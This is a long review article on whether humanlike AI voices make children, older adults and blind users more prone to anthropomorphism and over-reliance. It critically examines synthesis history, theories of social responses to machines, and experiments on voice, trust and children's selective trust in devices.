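# Humanlike AI Voices: Who Is Most Susceptible, and How to Protect Them Without Losing Accessibility

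## What a humanlike voice is and what susceptibility means

Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant answer spoken requests from phones, speakers and cars, and chatbots such as ChatGPT hold spoken conversations on almost any subject. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, cite a count of more than four billion devices with a voice assistant by late 2020. The best AI voices now come close to a human speaker in tone, rhythm and timing.

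The worry is that a humanlike voice will lead certain listeners into anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human), into believing the machine too readily, or into depending on it. Children are still learning what machines are. Many older adults first encountered talking machines late in life, and some live alone. Blind and low-vision people take in by ear much of what others read. In *How far should we trust the voice of AI?*, Schmitt (2025) argues that the more lifelike the voice, the more likely people are to overestimate what the system can do. Schmitt bases this on earlier research and real-world cases, not a new experiment, and experiments that measure what people do have given mixed results. Whether the worry is justified matters for design, because a natural voice may also make hours of listening bearable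 for someone who cannot read a screen.

### How machines came to sound human

The oldest method in commercial use builds speech from rules. A formant synthesiser calculates the sound from scratch, setting and continually adjusting the pitch, the formants (the resonances of the throat and mouth that make one vowel differ from another) and many other values. Dennis Klatt's 1980 synthesiser and DECtalk, the commercial product based on it, worked this way. Sproat (2006, *Computational Ling*) explains that engineers could adjust all these values, which made new voices easy to create, but the speech sounded mechanical because nobody had good models of how the values should change over time.

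Concatenative synthesis avoided that gap by joining pieces of real recordings. In unit selection, which the CHATR system pioneered in 1996, software searches a huge database of one person's speech for the pieces that best fit the sentence. Sproat judged the output very good at its best and silly at its worst. The speech sounded more natural when engineers altered the recordings less, so adding a new speaker or emotion required at least an hour of new recording.

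Neural synthesis spread after DeepMind published its WaveNet model in 2016. Engineers train a neural network on recorded speech, and the network generates the sound itself, with pitch and timing that follow patterns in the recordings. The rule-writers had lacked those patterns. Voices also became flexible again, because one network can produce many speakers and moods.

All these methods turn text into sound, so an assistant that uses them needs one program to transcribe the user, another to write a reply, and a synthesiser to read it out. Speech-to-speech models take in audio and generate audio directly, so the user's tone and timing can shape the reply. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell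 it to* that the new mode acknowledges users while they are still talking and slows down on request.

For most of this history, a machine-like voice was the best engineers could do. Now that it is a choice, it makes sense to ask which voice should be the default (the setting a product has unless someone changes it).

### Four features that studies often mix

Switching from a text chatbot to a spoken one changes several things at once. One is the modality, since the system now speaks, and another is how it sounds. A humanlike voice here means synthetic speech whose timbre, rhythm, intonation, breaths and hesitations resemble a person's, whatever words it uses. A machine-like voice sounds plainly artificial, though a listener may understand every word. Wording is separate from sound. "I feel sorry about that" is humanlike even on a screen, and the speech synthesizer DECtalk could say it in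 a flat drone. Social behaviour is what the system does in the exchange, such as acknowledging the user mid-sentence or asking after a sick relative. The line between sound and social behaviour is a little blurred, but an "um" inside the system's own sentence belongs to the voice, while a murmur timed to the user's sentence is social behaviour.

If people trust a spoken answer more than the same answer in text, the cause may be speech in general, in which case a more robotic voice would protect nobody. To isolate the effect of a humanlike sound, an experimenter has to change only the voice and keep the words and behaviour the same. Both voices should also be equally easy to understand, because listeners who miss part of the advice will follow less of it even if they trust the voice.

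Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, came close to this separation. In four experiments, people judged whether a human or a computer had created a script. They were more likely to infer a human creator when they heard the words spoken than when they read them. Watching a subtitled video of a person performing the script, without the voice, did not make them more likely to do so than reading the text. When the experimenters removed the natural variation in pace and intonation, the humanizing effect of speech disappeared. This suggests that the effect depends on how the voice sounds, not just on the words being spoken aloud. However, the experiments measured guesses about who created a script, and a listener can be quite sure that a machine is talking and still take its advice.

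Features can also interact. *Wired for Speech* (2005), a book on voice interfaces by the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and Scott Brave, concludes that systems with synthetic voices should not say "I", according to Sproat's review. The same pronoun works differently in different voices, so findings from a study that varies wording in only one voice may not apply to another.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish humanlikeness, a property of the design, from anthropomorphism, an inference in the user's mind. They note that research on robots often uses the words interchangeably, and that the widely used Godspeed questionnaire series combines items about humanlike appearance with items about attributed human qualities under the heading of anthropomorphism. A participant who rates a voice as "humanlike" on such a scale may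 only be accurately describing its design, without attributing human qualities to it.

### Two explanations of why people treat talking machines socially

Nass and Brave's explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, only people spoke, so it was useful to assume that a voice belonged to a person without checking. In a passage that Festerling and Siraj quote, they describe human brains as "wired to equate voices with people and to act quickly on that identification". People therefore apply the habits and prejudices they apply to each other to a talking machine, even when they know it is a machine. In one of the book's experiments, which Sproat summarises, participants heard auction goods described in a male or a female synthetic voice, and rated the descriptions as more credible when the voice's gender matched the stereotype of the product. The voices came from Festival, a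 1990s text-to-speech program, and were clearly artificial.

If an obviously artificial voice is enough to trigger the social response, then adding speech to a silent system should have a larger effect than making the voice more human.

Nass's wider research programme, Computers Are Social Actors, made the same claim for media in general. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, quotes its strongest form, from Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves: "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". Heyselaar then repeated one of the founding experiments. In the 1994 original, people rated a computer tutor 5.6 out of 10 when the same computer asked for the rating and 4.5 when another computer did. In the repetition, with 132 participants, both scores were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology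 while it is new and stop once it is familiar.

The experiment used text on a desktop computer, and its participants were about 23 years old on average, so it does not directly test the claim about voices. Participants may also have been polite to both computers because they assumed that networked computers share their answers. Even so, the experiment makes "all people, always" hard to defend. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues more cautiously that the social response should still hold for chatbots, because they are an emerging technology and give richer social cues than desktop computers could.

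In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo use three factors to explain why people anthropomorphize some things and not others. The cognitive factor, elicited agent knowledge, is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the thing. People know what it is like to be a person, and they know other people, so they use that knowledge to reason about anything whose inner workings they cannot see. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do. Sociality motivation is the wish for company. A voice acts mainly on the knowledge factor. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says that giving an object human traits such as eyes or a voice can trigger the idea of what is human.

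In this theory, the effect depends on how strongly a cue brings humans to mind. A more human-sounding voice should therefore produce more anthropomorphism, and the amount should vary with what a person knows and wants.

### What each explanation predicts for the three groups

Read strictly, Nass and Brave's account predicts that no one is especially susceptible. Children, older adults and blind people all have brains with the same evolutionary history, so all should respond socially to any voice. If one group reacted much more strongly than others to a change in sound, the account would need an added assumption, for instance that some listeners are better at correcting their first reaction.

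The three-factor theory makes more specific predictions. Young children know much more about people than about software, so they think first of what they know about humans. They also want to explain a device that puzzles them. Both factors suggest that children will anthropomorphize more than adults, and that a humanlike voice will increase this tendency more in children. However, Festerling and Siraj argue that children who grow up with voice assistants may develop a different idea of what the assistants are from the one adults have. In their earlier study, children said assistants could give fast, accurate facts because of their internet connection and programming. A child who trusts an assistant *as a machine* might not trust it more if its voice were more human. Another study they review found that children expected an assistant to make them laugh but were disturbed by the thought of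 one that laughed itself.

According to the theory, experience and loneliness matter for older adults, and age matters only to the extent that it goes with them. Someone who finds the device hard to predict has a stronger motive to explain it in human terms, and someone short of company has a stronger motive to find a companion in it. Zou and Huang (2026), in *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, surveyed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 and over who had watched videos of AI-generated characters playing family roles. Lonelier participants reported a stronger sense that the character was present and more empathy with it, which fits the theory. But everyone watched the same videos and nobody under 65 took part, so the survey can't show whether older people differ from anyone else or whether the voice affected participants' responses.

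The theory gives reasons to expect blind people to be both more and less susceptible. Long-time users of a screen reader (software that speaks the contents and controls of a screen) have heard synthetic speech for years as the ordinary output of a tool, which should make them less likely to think of the voice as a person. But a humanlike voice lacks the mechanical sound that marked the speaker as a machine, and a listener who cannot see the device or an on-screen label has fewer other reminders. Blindness in itself is no reason to expect a stronger wish for company. Someone who lost their sight last year and has little experience of synthetic speech may be closer in susceptibility to a sighted person of the same age than to a lifelong screen-reader user.

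Both explanations concern how people perceive and treat a machine, which does not necessarily lead to bad decisions. Festerling and Siraj cite experiments in which people trusted a prediction more when it came from an algorithm, and others in which people mistrusted technology that seemed too humanlike. Sounding like a machine might even be an advantage for questions of fact.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

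Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will be accurate, competent or well-meaning, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system says. Biswas and Lin (2026) make the same distinction in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* and add that whether reliance is appropriate depends on how accurate the advice is. Over-reliance is acting on advice that is wrong. If an assistant says to take two tablets when the correct dose is one, a listener who takes two has over-relied, even if they felt sceptical, while a listener who calls the assistant trustworthy but checks the packet and takes one has not.

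To measure over-reliance, an experimenter therefore has to give people some wrong advice and count how often they follow it. A questionnaire cannot measure it, and neither can an experiment in which the advice is always right. Ideally, the experiment also includes a comparison group that gets no advice, since some people would make the same mistake unaided.

Relying more on an assistant can be beneficial, depending on what the advice is about. Suppose a warmer voice makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, then for every hundred pieces of advice, people will follow nine more correct ones and one more wrong one. That is a good trade for film times, but it may be a terrible one for drug doses, where one mistake can cause serious harm.

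### A trusting group and a susceptible group

Claims that some group is "more vulnerable" to humanlike voices often confuse two findings. A baseline difference means that one group trusts or relies on an AI more than another group does, whatever voice the AI uses. Susceptibility to the voice, which statisticians would call an interaction, means that a more human voice raises one group's trust or reliance more than other groups'. This invented example shows the difference, using the share of wrong advice that each group follows.

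| Group | Machine-like voice | Humanlike voice | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| B | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| C | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

Group B is 20 points more trusting than group A with either voice, but the humanlike voice changes trust by the same amount in both groups. Only group C is more susceptible to the humanlike voice. Researchers who tested only that voice would have found B at 60% and C at 55%, and might well have concluded that B most needed protection from it.

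The remedies also differ. Switching everyone to the machine-like voice would bring C down to A's level, but B would still follow half of all wrong advice. B would need something else, such as more accurate answers or an easy way to check them. Blind users may resemble B, because a person who cannot see the object an AI system is describing may have to rely on the description, whatever the voice.

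Demonstrating susceptibility also takes many participants. With the invented figures and one decision per person, a study of group C alone would need about 58 people per voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point rise at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that C's rise exceeds A's by 15 points would take about 316 people per voice in each group, or more than 1,200 in all. A small study that finds "no difference between children and adults" in their response to the voice is therefore usually weak evidence that they respond alike. Ceiling effects can also hide susceptibility, because a group that already follows 90% of wrong advice has no room for a 25-point rise, however much the voice affects it.

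### What different kinds of evidence can answer

An experiment that assigns voices at random and plants wrong advice can show whether the sound of a voice changes over-reliance. If it includes two groups, it can also show whether one is more susceptible than the other. Many experiments cover only one group, so they can show that a voice matters to children or to older adults, but not that it matters more to them than to others. With young children, researchers often use a selective-trust task, in which the child chooses which of two informants to ask or believe. This measures behaviour, but the choice differs from the one a child has at home, where there may be one smart speaker and nobody else in the room.

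Listening tests address accessibility by measuring how well, how fast and how comfortably people understand natural and machine-like speech. Studies of blind people who use spoken AI descriptions can show when users check an answer and when they cannot. These studies are more relevant to users' baseline reliance on AI than to the effect of the voice.

Emotional dependence means feeling distress at losing access to a system or feeling a need for it as a source of comfort. It takes time to develop, so studying it calls for trials and field studies over weeks. But Phillips and de Visser expect that people may attribute less to robots as they become more familiar with how robots work. If so, a single laboratory session would overstate the effect.

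Product tests show how a system on sale responds when, for example, a tester poses as a child, and reports of harm show that a harm can happen. Neither measures how often harm occurs or separates the effect of the voice from the effect of the words. Tests of protective measures most directly inform the choice of protections. They can show whether a plainer voice or a spoken reminder that the speaker is a machine reduces over-reliance, and whether these changes make the system harder to use for people who depend on listening.

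## Experiments that change an AI's voice and measure trust

Adding speech to a chatbot can make people think slightly better of its answers. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90 ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the answers as text, and some, chosen at random, also heard a synthetic voice read them out. The answers were the same either way, except for an opening phrase that the experimenters varied separately ("Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found").

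Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also gave the system a higher anthropomorphism score, but by less than one point out of 25. The items came from the Godspeed series, so some people may have been rating only the voice. Speech made no detectable difference to how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere.

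Cohn and colleagues used a single voice, so their experiment tests modality, not humanlike sound.

Speech can also put people off. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) asked 343 British adults how likely they were to grant an imaginary app access to their personal data. Some read the request and others heard it in a synthetic voice. Listeners were less willing than readers to accept moderately intrusive requests, such as asking for a phone number and sharing it with other European companies. The two groups did not reliably differ on the mildest or the most intrusive requests. Some listeners said they would have preferred something in writing, and one said that an AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all".

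So even the effect of speech depends on what the system is saying. People may find a chatbot's answer slightly more credible when a voice reads it aloud, but they may find a spoken request for personal data less credible because they can't look back over the terms.

### More human voices and ratings of trust

*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) used the same script throughout to isolate the effect of the voice. Each of 785 people watched one three-minute video in which a user planned a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices: the basic text-to-speech voice on an Apple computer, a more advanced AI voice, a recording of a real man, or that recording altered to sound robotic. The altered recording was unpleasant to listen to, so the researchers ran their analysis both with and without it.

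When 216 other listeners rated short clips of the voices, they put the real man first, the advanced AI voice second and the Apple voice well behind. Viewers of the videos also anthropomorphized Otto to different degrees depending on the voice, but their trust did not change significantly on either of two questionnaires. One was designed for trust in people (competence, benevolence, integrity) and the other for trust in technology (functionality, helpfulness, reliability).

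The great strength of this experiment is its range of voices, from plainly artificial to actually human. Its weakness is that the viewers only watched somebody else make a successful booking, so they had no reason to doubt Otto and no advice to follow or reject.

### A symptom checker with two voices

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured how people used a voice's advice as well as what they thought of the voice. Their 81 participants worked through eight medical cases online, in German. For each, they read a short description of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Then a voice recommended a diagnosis and gave a reason in two or three sentences. It agreed with the participant in half of the cases and named a different diagnosis in the other half. Participants then chose again and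 rated their confidence again.

The humanlike voice came from ElevenLabs, which makes speech-generation software. The researchers set it to sound expressive and added audible breaths and the German hesitation "ähm". For the machine-like voice, they lowered the pitch of one of Microsoft's neural voices and slowed it slightly. Both voices delivered the same prewritten recommendations at matched loudness. Each participant heard one voice for four cases and then the other for the remaining four.

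Participants switched in 45.7% of trials when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by about one point on average, while contradiction hardly changed it. Which voice they heard made no detectable difference to switching, confidence or decision time. Yet when participants rated the two voices at the end, they found the humanlike one warmer, more pleasant, easier to understand and more trustworthy.

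People said they trusted one voice more but followed both about equally. This fits a 2021 survey of the field by Katie Seaborn and colleagues, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite. The survey found that listeners generally like humanlike voices better and often rate them as more trustworthy, but found inconsistent evidence that such voices change what people do.

### How much the null result can rule out

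In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study, contradiction raised the odds of switching with each voice. The increase was 3.66 times as large with the humanlike voice, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 38.99. A ratio of 1 would mean that the voice made no difference, so the result is compatible with no effect or a large effect in either direction.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the trials in which the voice agreed with the participant. People switched in only four of these 324 trials, so the ratio depends heavily on which voice was used in those four. The trials in which the voice disagreed are more informative, and they are the ones that matter for reliance. The model's published coefficients imply that a typical participant switched about 45% of the time after the humanlike voice contradicted them and about 42% of the time after the machine-like voice did. A rough calculation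 that treats the 162 such trials per voice as independent gives this difference a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way. The true effect of the humanlike voice could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 15.

A rise of 25 points, like that of the invented group C in the previous section, looks very unlikely in this sample, but a rise of 10 points still looks possible. A rise of that size could do real harm in medical advice.

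The evidence on confidence is more precise. Averaged over agreement and disagreement, the two voices' effects on confidence differed by at most about 0.15 of a point on the seven-point scale. If the humanlike voice had made people much surer of their final diagnosis, the experiment would probably have shown it.

The two voices also may not have differed much. Participants noticed the difference, but they rated both as fairly artificial, and both came from modern neural synthesis. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues say that a real human voice might have produced a different result. The added hesitations may also have worked against the humanlike voice. Earlier research that they cite found that filled pauses affect how confident a speaker sounds, and an adviser who says "um" before naming a disease may seem both human and unsure. Participants did not rate the humanlike voice as more competent than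 the other one.

On the other hand, they found it easier to understand, which should have helped it. That makes the null result a little more convincing.

About 85% of participants were under 35, and the researchers recruited most of them through their own extended networks, so the result provides very little evidence about older adults. The researchers also did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly file an analysis plan before collecting the data. This is less concerning than usual because they had predicted that the humanlike voice would have more influence and reported that it did not.

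Finally, the experiment measured reliance but not over-reliance. The researchers are not doctors, had no doctor check the cases, and did not define a correct diagnosis for any of them, so there is no way to tell how many of the switches were mistakes.

### Experiments in which the voice changed choices

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) found that the sound of a voice alone can change what people choose. In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, they played 101 people four pairs of meal suggestions and asked which meal in each pair appealed more. One pair was grilled chicken with roasted vegetables against grilled cod with asparagus. For 73 of the participants, an older concatenative voice described one meal in each pair and a neural voice described the other. These participants tended to choose the meal the neural voice described, an effect the researchers call small to medium.

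The participants did not seem to think the voice had mattered much. They said the way the assistant presented the meals had influenced them less than the ingredients, their familiarity with the cuisine and their past experience of similar dishes. Dubiel and colleagues therefore describe voice quality as a potential "dark pattern", a design that steers people toward choices that benefit a company.

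The effect is hard to attribute to humanlike sound, though. The older voice spoke at 100 words a minute and the neural voices at 150 and 180, and in a separate test 50 listeners found the older voice harder to understand. People may have preferred the meal they heard described more clearly. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.033 comes from a test with 146 observations, twice the number of participants. The researchers appear to have counted each person once for the options they chose and once for the options they turned down. If so, counting everyone once would raise the p-value to about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

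Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, report a far bigger effect. They tested 36 people in China, with an average age of about 23, on a website that simulated voice shopping and question-answering. All the voices were female Mandarin voices from the same commercial speech generator. With a neutral voice, participants chose the product the experimenters were trying to promote 2.9% of the time. An authoritative voice raised this to 35.3%, and an exaggerated version of that voice to 61.7%, a relative increase of 2,027.6% over the neutral voice.

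The large percentage increase compares 61.7% with 2.9%, a rise of 58.8 percentage points. In a sample this small, 2.9% probably represents a single choice. If one more person had picked the product after hearing the neutral voice, the reported increase would have been about 950%.

Even so, 58.8 points is a lot, and the question-answering results are more worrying than the shopping ones. In the question-answering task, the experimenters promoted a false answer, so it comes closer than the other experiments to measuring over-reliance. The share of people choosing the false answer rose from 22.7% with the neutral voice to 77.3% with the authoritative one.

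However, these results concern speaking style, not how human the voices sounded. The neutral voice was meant to sound like an ordinary commercial assistant, and the authoritative one was just a little slower and lower. Zhang and colleagues also made small changes to the texts to suit the voices, so part of the effect may come from the words. Expressive voices sometimes lowered trust. When the experimenters used a voice to persuade people that a false claim was true, an urgent voice lowered average trust from 4.78 to 3.85 on a seven-point scale, and a friendly one lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant thought the friendly voice was too casual for the subject. The researchers report that age made little difference, but nearly all their participants were in their early twenties, so the study was unlikely to detect an age effect.

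In a second experiment, Leschanowsky and colleagues played 594 British adults a request from an imaginary fitness app that ended "Please choose Decline or Accept". One group heard "Accept" spoken 20% faster than normal, another heard "Decline" sped up, and a third heard both words at normal speed. The researchers predicted that speeding up one word would make the other stand out and be chosen more often.

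For moderately intrusive requests, 55.8% of people accepted after a hurried "Accept", compared with 39.7% in the normal-speed group. This difference was the opposite of the prediction, but it was not statistically significant. After seeing that both altered versions seemed to raise acceptance, Leschanowsky and colleagues combined them and compared them with normal speech, which gave a p-value of 0.047. This is weak evidence because the result is barely significant and the researchers chose the comparison after looking at the data. They also advise caution.

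### Believing that an AI has feelings and following its advice

One worry about humanlike voices is that people who think a machine has a mind will rely on it more. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested this link using text instead of voice. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and let them change their answers. The advice came from earlier participants and was right only about 62% of the time. When it conflicted with their own answer, people switched in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy hardly improved, because the advice was no better than their own guesses.

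Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, and how capable it was of 20 mental states, from planning and reasoning to guilt and joy. Those who considered it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match). But they did not follow its advice more often, and if anything followed it slightly less (a correlation of −0.10). The researchers calculated that their data were about 50 times more likely if there was no relationship between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and following its advice than if there was a positive one.

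People who thought ChatGPT was intelligent (good at things like reasoning and remembering) followed its advice considerably more often, while people who thought it had feelings followed it slightly less often.

These are correlations, and people who see emotions in a chatbot may differ from others in many ways, so the results can't show what would happen if a designer made someone believe that a chatbot had feelings. Still, they cast doubt on the link between perceived feelings and trust. A voice could make a machine seem warm, and even conscious, without making anybody more willing to act on what it says about populations or diseases.

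They also suggest that the gap between ratings and behaviour depends on the question. When Colombatto and colleagues asked how much people trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task, the answers matched behaviour fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.41 for trust in general. Participants answered both questions at the end, so some may have inferred their trust from how often they had just followed its advice. But a specific question about the task is probably a better guide to reliance than a question about whether a voice sounds trustworthy.

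### What could reconcile the results

A voice may matter most when there is no right answer. Someone who likes chicken and cod about equally has little else to go on, so a pleasant voice may sway them. Dubiel and colleagues chose meals for this reason and did not expect an effect where people already had a clear preference. With the symptom checker, by contrast, participants could compare the reason given for the recommendation with the symptoms. This can't be the whole explanation, because the authoritative voice in the Mandarin experiment led people to choose false answers. A voice may also matter when people know too little about a subject to judge the answer, which is when over-reliance is most dangerous.

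People may also listen more critically when the stakes are higher, as with a diagnosis rather than a lunch suggestion. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' study said they would be more likely to check answers about health and medication than answers about travel. But the stakes in all of these experiments were imaginary, since no participant ate the meal, gave data to the fitness app or had the disease. Someone with real chest pain might examine the advice more carefully than a volunteer does, or might be frightened enough to accept whatever a calm voice tells them.

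The size of the contrast between voices may also explain why the results differ. The meal experiment compared an old, slow voice with modern ones, while the symptom checker used two modern voices that both sounded rather artificial. A wider contrast might have changed more diagnoses. But Haresamudram and colleagues tested the widest contrast of all and found no change in trust, although they measured only ratings.

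Whether people compare voices directly may matter as much as how different the voices are. In the meal experiment, participants heard two competing voices within a single decision. In the symptom checker, one voice gave all the advice for four cases in a row, and participants compared the two voices directly only when they rated them at the end, which is also when a difference in trust appeared. Viewers of the Otto videos each heard only one assistant's voice, and their trust ratings did not differ. If the effect depends on direct comparison, it matters mainly where a shop or platform could give a favoured product the nicer voice, and less for people who hear the same assistant every day and have nothing to compare it with.

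How competent a voice seems might explain more than any of these. In the symptom checker, the humanlike voice seemed warmer but not more competent, and it did not change behaviour. In the Mandarin experiment, an authoritative voice changed behaviour a great deal. Colombatto and colleagues found that people follow a system they consider intelligent, whether or not they think it has feelings. If perceived competence matters most, a calm and confident machine-like voice could cause more over-reliance than a chatty humanlike one, and making medical AI sound robotic, as some propose, would not by itself protect anyone. No experiment here tested this directly, which would require varying how human and how confident a voice sounds independently of each other.

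Chance may explain some of the disagreement. The effects on meal choices and permission requests are both close to the threshold of significance, and the very large effect comes from a study of 36 people. The symptom checker study most closely matches the ordinary case of one assistant giving advice in one voice. Its participants were mostly young adults, and for that group its results allow for a moderate effect of humanlike sound but make a very large one unlikely.

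## Experiments on children's trust in talking machines

Many researchers worry that children trust talking machines too much, but the experimental evidence is mixed. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that children often attribute humanlike qualities to conversational agents and overestimate their knowledge and reliability. In experiments, though, preschoolers usually stop trusting a voice assistant or robot once it makes obvious mistakes, and they sometimes forgive a person's mistakes more readily. Nearly all of these experiments compare a machine with a person, so they can't show whether a more human voice would make children trust the machine more.

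### The selective-trust task

Developmental psychologists designed the selective-trust task to study how young children decide whom to learn from. The child meets two informants. In many versions, both begin by naming familiar objects, and one gets the names wrong. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for example, the unreliable informant called a pair of trousers "shoes". The experimenter then shows the child something unfamiliar and asks which informant the child wants to ask about it. Finally, the informants give conflicting answers, and the child says which answer is right.

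In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues used a version without the opening mistakes. A child aged five or six sat in a room with an experimenter, a research helper called Sami and an Amazon Echo. The child had already greeted Sami and Alexa and had the chance to ask each a question. In one trial, the experimenter handed over a picture of a tarsier, a small furry animal with large eyes, said they did not know where tarsiers came from, and asked the child, "Who would you like to ask?"

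Both informants answered, whichever one the child chose. Alexa said tarsiers were from the Philippines and Asia, and Sami said Alaska and Antarctica. The experimenter repeated the two answers and asked where the child thought tarsiers were from.

The task works well with human informants. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) report that four-year-olds in particular come to mistrust a stranger who gets things wrong, although children may go on trusting someone they know well.

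### Asking a device and believing it

Wojcik and colleagues expected their 30 children to prefer Sami, because children tend to favour informants who resemble them. Instead, they usually asked to hear from the Echo. The statistical model's published coefficients imply that a typical child chose it about 70% of the time. When the children had to decide whose answer was right, they chose the Echo's about 60% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

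Wojcik and colleagues conclude that children enjoy asking devices questions but may not trust the answers. With only 30 children, the evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval for believing the Echo runs from about 47% to 73%, so the children may have had no preference or a strong one. The researchers also did not test whether the gap between asking and believing could be due to chance. Sami was in the room too, and some children may have felt it was rude to disagree with a person.

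The Echo's answers were always right and Sami's were always wrong, so believing the Echo was never over-reliance. A child who knew that Antarctica is covered in ice also had a good reason to doubt Sami.

Older children also don't necessarily choose the sources they trust most. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, asked 123 fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "Blickets", a word that almost none of them knew. In 74% of their answers, the children chose platforms, a category that included books as well as sources like Google. Yet they rated people as more trustworthy and expected to enjoy learning from them more. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the results suggest that how often a child consults a device is a poor measure of trust, since the child may use it because it is quick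 or because nobody else is free.

### How trust changes with age

*Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared 40 children aged four and five with 40 aged seven and eight. The children heard an unfamiliar voice assistant and a woman answer questions, some about facts and some about the experimenter, who was supposedly the woman's friend. The older children trusted the assistant more for facts and the woman more for personal information. Children were also more likely to remember statements they had believed.

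In *Is the Device Always Right?*, a conference talk on this work, Girouard (2021) reported that the younger children attributed more humanlike characteristics to the assistant than the older children did, and trusted it for personal information about the researcher. The older children trusted it for information about science and culture.

People who worry about humanlike machines would predict this pattern. The children who thought the assistant more like a person also trusted it about things that a friend would know and a new gadget would not. But four-year-olds differ from eight-year-olds in many ways, so their view of the assistant may not explain their trust. Li and colleagues also criticise the method. They say the assistant and the woman gave identical answers, and the children judged whether each was correct. Young children tend to say yes to such questions whoever is speaking.

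Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch avoided this problem in a second study, in which another 80 children chose which informant to ask. Their choices changed with age in the same way and were unrelated to what they thought each informant could know or to whether they had a voice assistant at home. However, as Li and colleagues point out, neither informant then answered, so the children had nothing to believe or reject.

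Li and colleagues tested whom participants asked for information and whom they believed, in a study of 90 Chinese children aged four to six and 30 adults, most in their early twenties. On video, a Xiaomi smart speaker and a woman gave conflicting names for invented objects, or conflicting advice about the customs of an invented people. Six-year-olds believed the speaker more often than four- and five-year-olds did, and adults believed it most often. These results count against the idea that young children are unusually ready to believe a machine.

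Both children and adults preferred to ask the speaker about objects rather than customs, but the topic made no reliable difference to whose answer they accepted. Children may have a sense of what a device is good for and still believe its answers on other topics.

Children's trust also depends on who the human is. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes a study in which Danovitch and two colleagues asked Chinese children aged five to eight questions such as how many days Mars takes to go around the sun (687). The children learned that the internet's answer was 600 and their teacher's was 700. They overwhelmingly sided with the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. They also preferred other children to the internet, although they realized that their friends knew no more than they did.

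The alternative source in that study was the internet in general, not a talking device. Its results may also reflect familiarity more than a preference for humans. Wojcik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which four-year-olds believed a familiar character over an unfamiliar one even when they knew the familiar one was unreliable. Children might be similarly loyal to a voice assistant that has told them bedtime stories for two years. Researchers would not see this loyalty in a laboratory session with a new device, and they could learn little about it from whether a family owns a smart speaker.

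### When the machine or the person makes mistakes

Children use a machine's past mistakes to decide whether to believe it. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues first had either the speaker or the woman misname familiar objects. Children aged three to five and adults then favoured whichever had been accurate, and the general preference for the speaker disappeared. Three-year-olds paid less attention to accuracy than older children and adults did.

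Some experiments suggest that young children are more tolerant of mistakes by people than of mistakes by machines. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted the human either way. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, studied 120 Singaporean children aged three to five and found that children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. When the informant had been wrong, only the younger children were more willing to accept new words from the human than from the robot.

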